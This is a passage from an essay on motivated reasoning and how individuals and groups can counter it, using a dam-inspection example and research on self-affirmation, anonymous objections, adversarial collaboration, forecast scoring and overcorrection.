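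The engineer could spend an evening assuming that the dam is sound. She might list the friends who would still want to see her, draft a statement withdrawing the warning, and find two other dams that nobody has inspected properly. She may discover that she would lose less than she feared. If she finds that she would lose her income and most of her friends, she has learned how strong her motive is to distrust the inspection.

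Someone who dreads a disaster and has built a life around preventing it needs one plan for what to do if it happens and another for what to do if it was never likely, so that she can bear to look at evidence for either. If she makes only the first plan, she may become calmer about the disaster but no more willing to accept that it is unlikely.

Imagining another world is meant to prepare someone to weigh the evidence, not to change their belief. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that it is not an argument and would move only someone who had no real reasons for their belief. That is true, but it doesn't count against using the exercise as preparation. A bigger worry is that picturing something vividly might make it seem more probable. A person can guard against this by writing down their estimate before and after the exercise. The two should match, since the exercise provides no new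 evidence.

No experiment described here tested the exercise. Since larger losses hardly increased the bias in Engelmann's experiments, lowering what someone stands to lose might not reduce the bias much. But losing a few pounds is very unlike losing a community. One person can't prevent every loss by planning, but friends can help by telling the engineer before any inspection that she will still be welcome if she changes her mind.

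#### Self-affirmation

Psychologists have tested a related idea much more thoroughly. According to self-affirmation theory, which Claude Steele proposed in 1988, people resist threatening information because they want to keep seeing themselves as good and capable. If they can restore that self-image another way, they should have less need to defend the threatened belief. Experimenters usually ask people to write about a value or quality that matters to them but is unrelated to the subject in dispute.

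The early results were promising. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000), people who first affirmed themselves by reflecting on a quality such as their sense of humour responded more favourably to essays that contradicted their views. In another study in the paper, affirmed participants viewed ambiguous information about abortion with less bias. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010) cite later work in which affirmation made people more willing to concede in a negotiation over abortion and less defensive about warnings that their behaviour put them at risk of disease.

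Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021) report much less encouraging results in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*. In 2018 Benjamin Lyons asked other researchers for their unpublished studies of self-affirmation in politics, whatever the results, and he included every study they offered. Affirmation had no overall effect across these studies, which covered policy attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy theories, hostility between parties and judgements of news sources.

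The theory predicts an effect mainly among people who feel threatened, such as strong partisans, so the researchers also tested whether affirmation helped them more than others. On a 0-to-1 scale for every outcome, the average extra effect was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.006). If that average is meaningful, affirmation is unlikely to have reduced these people's bias by much more than one hundredth of the scale.

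Lyons and colleagues urge caution about averaging such different outcomes. Their studies applied affirmation to new political questions and did not closely repeat the original experiments, so they may have lacked something affirmation needs to work. Some of their samples were small, but so were those in the earlier successful studies, which often found effects only under particular conditions that few researchers have tried to reproduce. One earlier study even found that affirmation pushed people with different environmental views further apart.

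Somebody facing unwelcome evidence loses nothing by spending ten minutes writing about her love of music, but she can't rely on it to help. Even if the original result holds, a person who becomes more favourable to every essay that contradicts her will overrate the bad essays as well as giving the good ones more of the weight they deserve.

### In a group

A group can't weigh a fact that nobody mentions. In Gelfand's experiment, fewer than half of the better-informed members shared what they knew after chanting together, and ordinary loyalty may have a similar effect in a campaign or a company. The simplest protection is to collect written, unsigned objections before anyone speaks, then read all of them aloud. This brings doubts into the discussion without penalizing the doubter, which the right to stay silent during a ritual does not do.

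Leaders should also keep their opinions to themselves until the end. Tetlock's participants shifted towards the views of a listener whose politics they knew, even though they would never have to work for that person. His earlier paper *Accountability* (1985) singled out the political scientist Alexander George's idea of "multiple advocacy" as a promising subject for research. In multiple advocacy, people from different parts of an organisation argue for different policies in a structured and balanced debate, without knowing what the leadership thinks. A community whose founders have published their views for twenty years can no longer keep those views hidden, so an outsider would have to run the debate and judge it.

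Some groups appoint a member to argue against the plan. Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests that this could give the critic a motive opposed to everyone else's, because people who knew which side they would argue became more favourable to that side as they read. She may then find faults that the others would miss. The others learn nothing from the fact that she objects, since she would have objected whatever the facts were, so they have to judge the faults she found. If they are pleased with themselves for hearing a critic but vote as before, the exercise has only made them more confident.

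A real sceptic is harder to ignore. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had published research suggesting that Germans with noble-sounding surnames such as König (king) had better careers, and newspapers around the world had reported it. Another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, doubted the finding and asked for their data. Their original analysis gave the same result again, but his method, which they agreed was better, showed no connection. They then published a commentary with him reporting this. Working with an opponent from the start, known as adversarial collaboration, would spare researchers the embarrassment of a public reversal, though it takes more time.

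#### Keeping score

Groups that make forecasts can also check them against what happens. A common method penalises each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under this method, a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating what she believes. If she believes an event has a 25% chance, her expected penalty is 0.1875 if she says 25%, 0.21 if she says 10% to sound calm, and 0.25 if she says 50% to sound worried.

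This rewards honesty, but it doesn't make a sincerely biased person less biased. To reduce the bias, the group has to look at its record, and an overall score can hide the bias. Suppose the members of a campaign make 100 forecasts, each giving an event a 30% chance. Half of the events would support the campaign's warning if they happened, and half would count against it.

| | Forecasts | Expected to happen | Happened |
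|---|---|---|---|
| Events that support the warning | 50 | 15 | 9 |
| Events that count against the warning | 50 | 15 | 21 |
| All events | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The forecasts look perfect when combined, but separating them shows that the members expected too much support for their warning and too little evidence against it. If the events were independent and the forecasts were sound, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The members should then find out why they were wrong, since a mistaken theory could produce the same pattern as motivated reasoning.

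Scoring works best for questions that are resolved often. Fifty forecasts about next month's inspections would take a small group a few evenings, but nobody can score fifty forecasts about extinction. A group can score shorter-term predictions instead, though the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between accuracy on such questions and people's estimates of the risk of extinction. A tournament that rewards only the winner also encourages forecasters to make extreme predictions and hope for luck, because doing so can improve their chance of coming first.

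### Correcting too far

Someone who has read about motivated reasoning may start to distrust anything she is glad to hear. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) found a similar reaction in a laboratory. They brought certain personality traits to people's minds in one task, then asked them to judge someone in a seemingly unrelated task. The first task normally shifted judgements towards those traits, but people whom the experimenters had reminded of it judged in the opposite direction, apparently because they overcorrected for its influence. Many other findings about such subtle influences have failed to replicate, and the participants had no emotional investment in the conclusion, so the study shows only that overcorrection is possible.

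Overcorrecting could do as much damage as the original bias. After five balanced pairs of items with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4, a reader who gives full weight to unwelcome items but only half to welcome ones would go from 50% confidence to 3%, while a reader with the opposite habit would go to 97%.

She can make the same mistake with a single item. An unwelcome study with a ratio of 1/4 should take her from 50% to 20%. If she weighs it correctly but assumes she discounted it by half, she will count it twice and end up at 6%. Doubling the weight is right only if she had given the study half its weight, and she usually can't tell that by looking inward.

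Correcting how she handles evidence is safer than adjusting the final number. If she normally double-checks only bad news, she should double-check good news too. If she stops reading when she feels reassured, she should decide beforehand how many studies to read. The only downside of these changes is the time they take, even if she had no bias to begin with.

People who fear a disaster are especially likely to overcorrect against good news, because they may have heard that dread makes people complacent. When an inspector reports that the dam is sound, a resident who notices her own relief might decide the report is too good to be true. Her relief is a reason to check the inspector's measurements as carefully as she would have checked alarming ones. If she finds no more wrong with them than she would have accepted in alarming ones, she should lower her estimate of the danger by the full amount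 the evidence supports.
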